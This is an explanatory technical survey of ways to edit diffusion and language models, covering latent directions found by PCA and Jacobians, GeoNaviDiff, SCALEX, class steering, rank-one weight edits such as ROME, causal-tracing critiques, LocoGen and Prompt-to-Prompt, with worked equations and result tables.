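Haas and colleagues adapted methods from GANs to look for directions without CLIP. They worked mainly with a face model whose bottleneck has 512 channels of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768 numbers. That is a sixth as many as in the image, but each step has its own set, so a full code for 1,000 steps has about 33 million numbers, compared with 512 in StyleGAN2's W.

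*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* adapts GANSpace, which uses PCA to find editing directions in GANs. The method generates many images, saves the bottleneck activations at each denoising step and runs PCA separately for every step. Each editing direction combines the components of the same rank from all steps. The leading components changed pose, gender, age and smile. Random directions of the same length had little effect, and longer ones degraded the image.

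For named attributes, they selected generated faces with a classifier, as InterFaceGAN does, but took the difference of means instead of fitting a hyperplane. The resulting directions mixed attributes much as GAN directions do, so Haas and colleagues applied InterFaceGAN's correction. To remove several attributes at once, they put the unwanted directions into the columns of a matrix V and kept the part of v₀ at right angles to all of them:

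v = (I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ) v₀

They tested the correction by editing 100 random faces, repeating the experiment ten times and scoring the changes with CLIP. The glasses direction had these effects:

| Glasses direction | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| After projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The original glasses direction changed apparent age and gender about twice as much as it changed the glasses score. Projection removed most of these side effects but more than doubled the effect on hats. After projection, each of the five directions tested changed its intended attribute more than any other, though sometimes by less than before. For example, the gender direction's effect on gender fell from 0.66 to 0.39. As in GANs, directions at right angles in the internal space need not have separate effects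 in the image.

### Directions from the Jacobian

PCA over many images mostly found broad changes, and apart from the smile it gave no controls for small features such as the eyes. Haas and colleagues therefore looked for the directions with the largest effect on one particular image. The Jacobian J = ∂ε/∂h measures how much each number in the predicted noise ε changes with a slight change to each number in the bottleneck h. Its leading right singular vectors are the unit directions v that maximise ‖Jv‖. This resembles SeFa, but SeFa uses a fixed weight matrix, while J differs for every image and denoising step.

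For the face model, J has 196,608 × 32,768 entries, about 6.4 billion. Haas and colleagues avoided computing it by using power iteration, which starts from a random v and repeats

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

The singular vectors of J are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, and each multiplication by JᵀJ enlarges the component with the largest eigenvalue most. If the two largest eigenvalues are 9 and 1, each round makes the first component nine times larger relative to the second, so v soon points almost exactly along the first. To find several directions, the algorithm updates a set of vectors together and keeps them at right angles to each other.

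Each round needs only two derivatives. The product Jv is the rate at which the output changes as the bottleneck moves along v:

Jv = d/da ε(x, h + av), at a = 0

If Jv is held fixed, the gradient of the dot product ⟨ε, Jv⟩ with respect to h is JᵀJv. Software for training neural networks computes both Jv and JᵀJv without storing J.

The directions found this way opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. A direction computed for one face usually had a similar effect on others. Users could also mark a region, and the algorithm would look for the directions that changed it most. For models trained on images of churches and bedrooms, however, the directions from both PCA and the Jacobian were harder to interpret. Faces in the training set are aligned, so an eye or mouth always occupies roughly the same place in the bottleneck, which probably helps a fixed vector work across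 images.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edited the noisy image xₜ instead of the bottleneck. They used the U-Net's features to decide which changes to xₜ matter. With J now standing for ∂h/∂x, the squared length of a small step dx becomes

‖J dx‖² = dxᵀ JᵀJ dx

This pullback metric measures distance in one space by the distance it produces in another. Many changes to the pixels of a noisy image xₜ barely affect the bottleneck, so they count as short. The directions that change the bottleneck most form a local basis, and moving xₜ along one of them at a chosen step edits the image. Because the edit is made before the U-Net shrinks the image, it changes the features in the skip connections as well as the bottleneck.

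### Skip connections and the norm of the bottleneck

Editing only the bottleneck leaves the skip connections unchanged. Haas and colleagues showed the effect of this by swapping the bottleneck features of two generated faces at every step while keeping each image's noise. Gender and other broad features of the person switched, but the backgrounds did not. The bottleneck therefore controls much of the main content but does not encode the whole image.

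The second half of the U-Net is trained to combine bottleneck and skip features from the same image. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, studied what happens when the bottleneck features come partly from another image. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found that the norms (lengths) of the bottleneck and skip features are correlated, and that breaking this correlation causes visible artefacts.

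Adding a vector usually does break it:

‖h + λΔh‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ⟨h, Δh⟩ + λ²‖Δh‖²

The norm grows even when Δh is perpendicular to h and the middle term is zero. Adding a perpendicular shift of norm 5 to a bottleneck vector of norm 10 gives a norm of √125, or about 11.2, while the norm of the skip features stays the same. Linear interpolation between two bottleneck vectors shrinks the norm instead. For example, the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of norm 1 has norm 0.71.

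Jeong and colleagues avoided this by first matching the norms of the two vectors and then moving between them along an arc of a sphere, which keeps the norm constant. Their result is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' finding that shifts preserve image quality, because Asyrp's training loss penalises unnecessary changes and so tends to keep shifts small, whereas replacing or blending whole bottlenecks can alter the norm much more.

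### GeoNaviDiff: transferring StyleSpace controls

StyleGAN2's StyleSpace has clean controls for small features, but the model often reconstructs photographs poorly. Diffusion models reconstruct photographs better but have less clean controls. To combine these strengths, Sun and colleagues trained a network, the Navigator, to translate a StyleSpace edit into a change in the diffusion model's bottleneck activations.

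The training data come from matched pairs of images generated by StyleGAN2. An encoder inverts a photograph N into style parameters s. StyleGAN2 then generates a reconstruction R from s, and an edited version V from s with one style channel changed. R and V therefore differ only in the edit. Comparing N with V would mix the edit with StyleGAN2's reconstruction errors, and would show a difference even when the edit was zero.

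Sun and colleagues add the same random noise to all three images, pass them through the frozen U-Net and scale each bottleneck to length 1. The results p_N, p_R and p_V are points on a sphere. The edit is the shortest arc from p_R to p_V, which they describe by a tangent vector, one that touches the sphere at p_R and points along the arc:

ξ = θ · (p_V − cos θ · p_R) / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the two points, so the length of ξ equals the length of the arc.

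This vector belongs at p_R, but the edit has to start from the photograph at p_N. A vector that runs along the surface at one point of a sphere generally sticks out of it at another. Parallel transport corrects this by carrying the vector along the arc from p_R to p_N and turning it with the surface:

ξ* = ξ − [⟨ξ, p_N⟩ / (1 + ⟨p_R, p_N⟩)] · (p_R + p_N)

For example, on a circle, let p_R = (1, 0), p_N = (0.6, 0.8) and ξ = (0, 0.3). The fraction is 0.24 / 1.6 = 0.15, and p_R + p_N = (1.6, 0.8), so ξ* = (0, 0.3) − (0.24, 0.12) = (−0.24, 0.18). Its length is still 0.3, and it is perpendicular to p_N. Without transport, most of ξ would point outwards at p_N and lengthen the bottleneck vector instead of rotating it.

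The Navigator learns to predict ξ* from the change in style parameters, the denoising step and the photograph's bottleneck. At editing time it needs neither StyleGAN2's edited image nor a separate network for each attribute. The bottleneck moves along the sphere by

p' = cos‖ξ*‖ · p_N + sin‖ξ*‖ · ξ* / ‖ξ*‖

and then returns to its original norm. Sun and colleagues also run an unedited copy of the denoising process alongside the edited one. The Navigator always takes its input from the unedited copy, so errors at one step don't feed into its later predictions.

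They compared GeoNaviDiff with ten other methods on three sets of images. It had the best score on every measure they reported, and these are the results against Asyrp:

| Images | FID, Asyrp | FID, GeoNaviDiff | Leakage, Asyrp | Leakage, GeoNaviDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 53.9 | 26.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Animal faces | 20.9 | 13.7 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Cars | 28.5 | 18.9 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

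Leakage measures how far an edit spreads to other parts of the image, and lower is better for both scores. On human faces, GeoNaviDiff also scored 0.76 for disentanglement, compared with 0.61 for the next best method.

GeoNaviDiff changes the source of the controls, the path of the edit and the way steps follow one another, which could each contribute to its improvement over Asyrp. In example images where Sun and colleagues added these parts one at a time, the Navigator made the target attribute more accurate, and movement along the sphere better preserved the person's identity. The unedited copy mainly helped with strong edits. The method needs a StyleGAN2 trained on the same kind of picture, so it can't supply controls for subjects that GANs model badly. *RemEdit* (2026) also follows curved paths, but uses a network module to learn the shape of the space.

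### SCALEX: directions from prompts

In a text-to-image model, a prompt can supply the direction. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts and saved the bottleneck activations, mainly to look for biases. They found activations from ordinary sampling too noisy and too dependent on the denoising step, so they added a latent consistency model, a modification that lets the network predict the finished image in one pass, and used the bottleneck activations from that pass. Activations can differ between steps even though Asyrp found that one shift works at many steps.

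To measure a gender bias, they compared a neutral prompt such as "a doctor" with versions that specify a female or male doctor:

Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral)

where d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt lies closer to the male one. For pilots Δ was 0.047, and fewer than 2% of images from the neutral prompt showed women. For teachers it was almost exactly zero, with 58% women. The order was not perfect. Doctors had a higher Δ than chefs (0.017 against 0.014), although 45% of the generated doctors and only 12% of the chefs were women. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the prompts may also differ in age, style or background, which would affect the distance.

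They also applied the method to 24,700 captions of food photographs without choosing any attribute in advance. The only common feature in one cluster of activations was square plates, and another cluster contained rectangular plates. Adding the vector for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracting the one for "a portrait of a man" turned a generated king, farmer and scientist into women. These examples suggest that the vectors can control the output as well as describe it, but Zeng and colleagues tested the descriptions far more thoroughly. SCALEX needs a U-Net bottleneck to read activations from.

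### Class directions from noised images

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, computed directions for making a model trained without labels generate a chosen class, such as hamsters. Before any sampling, they added noise to existing labelled photographs, passed each through the U-Net once, and computed the directions from the resulting activations. Recording activations while the model generated hamsters would be slow if it rarely generated them.

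Linear probes showed when this shortcut works. The probes could barely identify the class from activations of noised photographs at high noise, but their accuracy exceeded 80% at low noise. They could predict the class of the final image from activations during the model's own sampling, even at high noise. This difference makes sense with DDIM because the starting noise already determines the image, while random noise added to a photograph hides its content. Directions from low noise levels were similar to those from intermediate levels, but not to those from high ones.

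The method therefore uses two kinds of guidance. At high noise, it compares two simple denoisers based on PCA, one for the target class and one for all images:

D(x) = μ + V · diag(ν / (ν + σ²)) · Vᵀ(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean image, V contains the principal components, ν contains their variances, and σ² is the noise variance. A component with variance 4 keeps 80% of its size when σ² = 1 and only 10% when σ² = 36. As noise increases, D approaches μ, and the difference between the two denoisers approaches the difference between their mean images in pixel space.

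At intermediate and low noise, Wang and colleagues add a direction to the activations, usually in the last block before the bottleneck. They train a classifier f to separate the target class from everything else and average its gradients over N examples:

M = (1/N) · Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions to which the classifier responds most. Training repeats several times, each time giving these directions more weight, and a combination of them becomes the unit vector v. The edit is

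H' = H + w · ‖H‖ · v

so its size follows the size of the current activation H, though the norm still changes.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, 96.6% of the images generated with Wang and colleagues' method belonged to the target class. The best method that used the gradients of an existing classifier reached 77.1% and took 16 times as long. With the activation direction alone, Wang and colleagues' method still reached 94.8%. On four ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 59.8% for the gradient method. For four bird species, most of them absent from the diffusion model's training data, its accuracy was only 14.1%, compared with 2.2% for the gradient method. Wang and colleagues' method had the advantage of using labelled examples of each target, which the gradient methods did not use.

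Correlations in the training data also affect these directions. In the face collection, 97% of blond people are women, so a direction for blond hair can also encode gender. The method succeeded in generating blond men, who make up 1% of the collection, 68.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the gradient method, but its face images scored worse for quality. Wang and colleagues also tried the procedure on SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer with no bottleneck. Adding the activation direction to the high-noise guidance raised accuracy on ImageNet classes from 12.9% to 61.3%, but the FID of 151.8 was much worse than the 98 they obtained with a U-Net.

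## Rewriting stored associations in StyleGAN2, GPT and Stable Diffusion

The edits described so far change an image's code or the activations that produce it, so a user has to repeat them for every new image. Editing the model's weights instead affects everything it generates afterwards. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed one layer of StyleGAN2 so that it generated churches with pointed spires in place of domes. Bau later helped to apply the equation behind this edit to facts in GPT models, and other researchers used a similar equation to remove artists' styles from Stable Diffusion.

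### The rank-one edit

A matrix W can serve as a memory. Multiplying it by a key vector k returns a value vector v:

v = Wk

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the matrix W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ returns every value exactly, because multiplying W by one key cancels the terms for all the others. A trained layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so its keys overlap, and changing the value for one key also changes the values for others. Bau and colleagues looked for the edit that changes those other values least.

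They treat the existing weights W₀ as the matrix that minimises the total error over all stored pairs:

W₀ = argmin Σ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²

Let the keys be the columns of a matrix K and the values the columns of V. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

W₀C = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

C is the second moment of the keys and shows which directions they take most often. The assumption about W₀ holds if the stored values are the layer's current outputs.

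Now the user wants a key k* to return a new value v*. The new weights W₁ have to minimise the same error while satisfying W₁k* = v*. The constraint adds one unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier, for each entry of v*. With these numbers collected in a vector Λ, the condition for the minimum becomes

W₁C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W₀ and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the edit:

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

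Multiplying both sides by k* and setting the result to v* then gives Λ:

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the user wants and the value the layer returns now. The change to the weights has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The layer returns the same value as before for any key at right angles to C⁻¹k*.

For example, suppose a layer stores the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and W₀ is the identity matrix, so the layer maps each key to itself. Then C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the user wants (1, 0) to map to (1, 2), then C⁻¹k* = (2/3, −1/3), the denominator is 2/3, the gap is (0, 2) and Λ = (0, 3). The update has rows (0, 0) and (2, −1), so W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0).

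The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 2). The outputs for the other two keys each move by 1, with (0, 1) returning (0, 0) and (1, 1) returning (1, 2), for a total squared error of 2. A simpler update along k* itself would have left the output for (0, 1) unchanged but moved the output for (1, 1) to (1, 3), for a squared error of 4. The factor C⁻¹ makes the total squared error as small as the constraint allows.

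### New rules for StyleGAN2

In one StyleGAN2 layer, a key is the 512-channel vector at a single position of the feature map. The value is the 3 × 3 patch of 256 channels (2,304 numbers) that the layer outputs around that position. Similar parts of different images have similar keys, so one edit changes all of those parts.

To specify an edit, a user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another and marks a few more places where the change should apply. In one case, a user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse's head and marked the heads of other horses. The pasted object supplies the new value, and the marked places determine the direction of the update. The formula for Λ does not hold for the nonlinear steps in StyleGAN2's layers, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k* and found Λ by gradient descent, which took about eight seconds. The edited model then generated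 horses of many shapes wearing hats, although the training photographs contained no horses with hats.

On 10,000 generated images, a rank-ten version of the dome edit changed 92% of dome pixels, while fine-tuning all the generator's weights on the same example changed 41%. Outside the domes, a measure of visible difference was 0.02 for the edit and 0.36 for fine-tuning. Training a whole layer without restricting the direction of the weight change altered 81% of dome pixels, with a visible difference of 0.29 elsewhere. Most of the reduction in unwanted changes therefore comes from restricting the direction, not from editing only one layer. The method had a smaller effect on faces. An edit that added smiles raised the share of smiling faces only from 78% to 84%, while the unrestricted version reached 91% but produced much less realistic faces.

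The edit also removed watermarks that StyleGAN2 had learned from stock photographs. In 1,000 images, the original model produced 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 most relevant units, as in GAN dissection, left 6 at the bottom, and a rank-one edit left none. After a similar change to a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window dimmed the reflections on the table instead of brightening them.

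Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the rank-one edit to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They used one artificial example to make a classifier treat snowy roads as ordinary roads, which helped it recognise several kinds of vehicle in snow more reliably. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. The edit introduced errors on only 3 of 246 ordinary test images that contained snow.

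### ROME: editing facts in GPT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the equation to change facts in GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They first had to decide which of a transformer's many matrices to edit, and for this they developed causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

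- The clean run records every internal state and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- The restored run repeats the corrupted run but replaces one internal state with its value from the clean run.

The effect of a state is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

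effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this came from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

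Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. The last subject token is a natural place for the lookup in GPT because each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "Space Needle", for example, the computation at "Space" has no access to "Needle".

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second matrix of one MLP as the memory. The key k* is the vector that enters this matrix at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. Gradient descent finds the value v*, an output of the matrix that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that an edit placing the Space Needle in Paris does not stop the model from describing it as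 a tower. C comes from a sample of Wikipedia text. No nonlinear step follows the matrix inside the MLP, so the formula for Λ applies directly.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduces CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt, to test ROME. The edit score is the percentage of cases in which the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for reworded prompts. The neighbour score measures how often similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, keep their correct answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three.

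| Model and method | Edit | Paraphrase | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
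| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J taught it the new fact but also made it give wrong answers about most neighbouring subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected those subjects, but the edit often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems. The scores are fairly lenient, because the model only has to give the new answer a higher probability than the old one, not rank it first. Fifteen volunteers who read longer generated texts found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model that learns that the Space Needle is in a different city does not learn to name it as one of that city's landmarks. A later method, MEMIT, spreads updates over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

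### Tracing and the best layer to edit

ROME worked best on average in the middle layers, where causal tracing effects were also largest on average, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing effects and editing success also match for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should succeed most at layers with a large tracing effect.

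Causal tracing effects did not predict edit success. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Editing layer 6 changed many facts that tracing had located in layers 16 to 20.

The result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with other editing methods, and on GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as training the model to give the correct answer when the subject is noisy. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. They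 suggest this is because an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. On this view, tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, which need not be the best place to edit the fact.

Work on undoing edits supports the idea that an edit overrides the original association. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect and remove false facts inserted by an attacker. They split each edited matrix into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest part was almost parallel to ROME's update (cosine similarity 0.98). Removing the 11 largest parts restored the original answer in 94.5% of cases, without any information about the edited fact. So although ROME's update changes other outputs as little as possible, it can still be among the largest components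 of the edited matrix. The update stood out less in newer models, and in Qwen2.5-7B the same procedure restored at most 63% of the answers.

The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris traced to layers 16, 12 and 20 under three different phrasings. These are single examples, but if they are typical, one tracing result cannot identify the best layer for a fact.

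Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide, but argue that better ways of locating facts help. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it may favour the parts that turn a fact into an answer over the parts that look it up. An edit there could leave the old fact in the activations, where another kind of question might still retrieve it. Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict an athlete's sport, then fine-tuned only the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These edits held up better in multiple-choice questions than edits to the parts chosen by tracing. When the models were retrained on half of the original facts, they also recovered less of the other half. The edits used gradient descent, so they do not show that locating facts would improve ROME. *Precise Localization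 of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports fewer changes to similar but unrelated facts than editing methods that rely on tracing.

The last subject token has proved more reliable than the choice of layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing and editing experiments on LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words over several steps. Every token in these models can receive information from the whole text, so the explanation based on word order does not apply. Edits still worked best in the early to middle MLPs at the last subject token, although the tracing effect there was weaker and more spread out than in comparable GPT-style models.

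Park and Jo first computed v* with the whole answer masked. These edits worked for one-token answers but failed more often as answers grew longer, because during generation the model also passes through states in which only part of the answer is filled in. Including partly filled answers in the computation restored much of the performance. The problem hardly shows up on CounterFact, because 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA.

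### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They added noise to the input vector of a term such as "Van Gogh", so the image no longer followed the prompt, and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. In the U-Net, they restored the layer at every denoising step. They tested objects, styles, colours and actions, and judged each result by its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a caption.

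Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore the missing attribute, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer at the bottleneck restored only actions. Most of the other effective layers were self-attention or convolutional blocks, which was unexpected because information from the prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention.

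The result for the CLIP text encoder was much simpler. The encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP. For all four kinds of attribute, the only state that mattered was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token. This is the same token position as in GPT, but the layer and type of module are different.

Basu and colleagues used this state for an editing method called Diff-QuickFix. It changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer, so that a caption with an unwanted concept produces the output of a replacement caption. If k is the vector that enters the matrix for the old caption, v the output for the replacement and W′ the original matrix, the new matrix W minimises

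Σ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + β‖W − W′‖²

The number β sets how strongly the method resists changing the weights. The solution is

W = (βW′ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(βI + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. For a single pair this simplifies to W = W′ + (v − W′k)kᵀ / (β + kᵀk), another rank-one edit. Unlike ROME, it reaches the new value only approximately, and it uses k where ROME uses C⁻¹k. It therefore limits changes to the weights in general, without giving extra protection to the keys that the model uses most.

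An edit took less than a second, about a thousand times faster than fine-tuning the U-Net, and lowered the CLIP scores of unwanted concepts about as much as fine-tuning did. When the method replaced an outdated US president, the old president's score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the new president's rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The method could also remove 50 artists' styles. The same edit had almost no effect in the other 11 self-attention layers, so tracing identified the right layer to edit in this encoder, though not in GPT-J.

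### Replacing the prompt in a few layers

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the single decisive state in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in SDXL, a larger successor, or in DeepFloyd, a model from another group. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 each use one CLIP-type encoder, while SDXL combines two and DeepFloyd uses T5, an encoder trained only on text. SDXL may lack a single decisive state because restoring a state in one encoder leaves the noise in the other, though the researchers did not test this explanation. Only about 5% of SDXL's U-Net layers could restore an attribute, and no layer in DeepFloyd's U-Net had a strong effect.

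Basu and colleagues replaced tracing with LocoGen, which gives most cross-attention layers the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and a few neighbouring layers a neutral one, such as "a house in the style of a painting". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tests every group of neighbouring layers of a given size to find the smallest size that can remove the style.

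Causal tracing restores information while LocoGen removes it, and the two tests can disagree. A layer may fail to restore a style when all the other layers receive a corrupted prompt, yet still be necessary for that style when they receive the correct one. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, cross-attention layers 8 and 9 controlled style, and layers 6 and 7 controlled both objects and facts. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, a group of at most five controlled each type of attribute. Five people compared 132 pairs of images generated with and without LocoGen's intervention, and confirmed the expected change in 93% of cases.

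The matching editing method, LocoEdit, applies the Diff-QuickFix equation to the key and value matrices of the selected layers. These matrices convert text vectors into the K and V of cross-attention, and after the edit they produce for "Van Gogh" what they previously produced for "painting". They are linear and receive the same text vectors at every denoising step, so a single closed-form edit works for the whole run. An earlier method, TIME, edited these matrices in every layer, but editing only the selected layers worked better in Basu and colleagues' comparison. LocoEdit removed styles and objects and updated facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, though styles faded less in the last two.

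Neither method worked well on DeepFloyd. The controlling layers depended on the prompt, starting at layer 6 for facts about the British monarch and layer 12 for facts about the US president, and editing them was not very effective. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 encoder, in which every token receives information from the whole prompt. Tokens after the subject can therefore carry information about it, but the edit changes only the response to the last subject token.

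Park and Jo's results suggest that this kind of attention is not a sufficient explanation, because edits at the last subject token worked in LLaDA and Dream. How a model uses the text vectors may also matter. A U-Net receives the encoder's final vectors for all tokens directly, so any copy of "Van Gogh" in a later token's vector can still affect the image. An edit inside a language model is made earlier, and later layers can pass its effect to other tokens.

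### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for a faster way to choose layers in models without a U-Net. LocoGen has to generate images for every candidate group. Their method generates images only from the original prompts and records how much each word adds to the image tokens in each block. For word j and image token i, the attention contribution is

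contᵢⱼ = ‖Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ Wₒʰ‖

where h runs over the parallel attention heads in the block, a is the attention weight, v is the word's value vector and Wₒ is the head's output matrix. The score measures the size of the vector that the word actually adds. An attention weight alone can mislead, because a large weight on a tiny value vector has little effect. The method averages the scores over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and selects the K blocks with the highest averages.

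Zarei and colleagues then gave the selected blocks a neutral prompt, as in LocoGen, because a high score does not prove that a block matters. They tested three diffusion transformers on artists, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. PixArt-α takes in the prompt through cross-attention. FLUX carries the prompt as a second stream of tokens, so they ran it on the original and neutral prompts and copied the neutral text tokens into the selected blocks. The third model, SANA, uses a small language model to encode the prompt.

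In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in 4 of 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style required 6 to 8 blocks, and removing Van Gogh's required about 12. Knowledge was more concentrated in SANA than in PixArt-α. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities were easier to remove than animals, which suggests that more blocks contribute to common subjects such as animals.

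Zarei and colleagues compared the scores with an exhaustive search over groups of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The blocks with the highest scores reduced a measure of style similarity by 0.070, and the best group from the search reduced it by 0.081. Using the scores was roughly 28 times faster, but the reduction was about a seventh smaller.

PixArt-α can concentrate a style in a few blocks of its denoiser even though, like DeepFloyd, it uses a T5 encoder. This type of encoder may still hinder edits at a single token, but replacing the whole prompt avoids that problem. A text encoder runs once per image, so all the information the denoiser receives about a name comes from that single run. The denoiser uses the encoder's output in many layers and at every denoising step, so an attribute can enter the image by several routes.

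To make lasting changes, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned the selected blocks instead of solving for new weights. Training 5 of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed artists' styles about as well as training all of them, took 15 to 20% less time and used about 30% less memory. It also did less damage to other styles and to general image quality. To teach the model a particular dog from a few photographs, they trained the 9 blocks most responsible for dogs in general. The model then followed prompts such as "in origami style" more closely than after full fine-tuning, and its images of huskies and golden retrievers changed less.

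## Editing Stable Diffusion through attention and text embeddings

In Stable Diffusion, researchers can inspect and edit the text encoder's vectors for the words in a prompt and the cross-attention layers that use those vectors. StyleGAN2 has neither. The vector and attention weights for "hat" are tied to that word from the start, whereas a principal component has no name until someone looks at what it changes. Even so, changing the vector or attention weights for "hat" may affect more than the hat. Most of the methods below leave the model weights unchanged and edit one image at a time, while editing the model weights in the cross-attention layers changes the response to a word in every image.

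### Prompt-to-Prompt

Changing one word of a prompt usually changes the whole picture, even when the starting noise stays the same. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, found that they could keep the layout by reusing part of the cross-attention computation. They worked with Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google with a U-Net denoiser. In each cross-attention layer, the softmax produces a matrix of weights, M, and the output is MV. The weights for one word at all positions form that word's attention map. In an image of a bear, the map for "bear" is brightest where the bear is. M therefore describes where each word acts, and V what it contributes. Prompt-to-Prompt combines the M of the original prompt with the V of the new one:

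1. Start two runs from the same noise, one with each prompt.
2. At each denoising step, save the original run's maps, M, and the edited run's own maps, M*.
3. Combine M and M* into new maps, using a rule that depends on the type of edit.
4. Repeat the edited run's step with the combined maps, keeping the values V from the new prompt.

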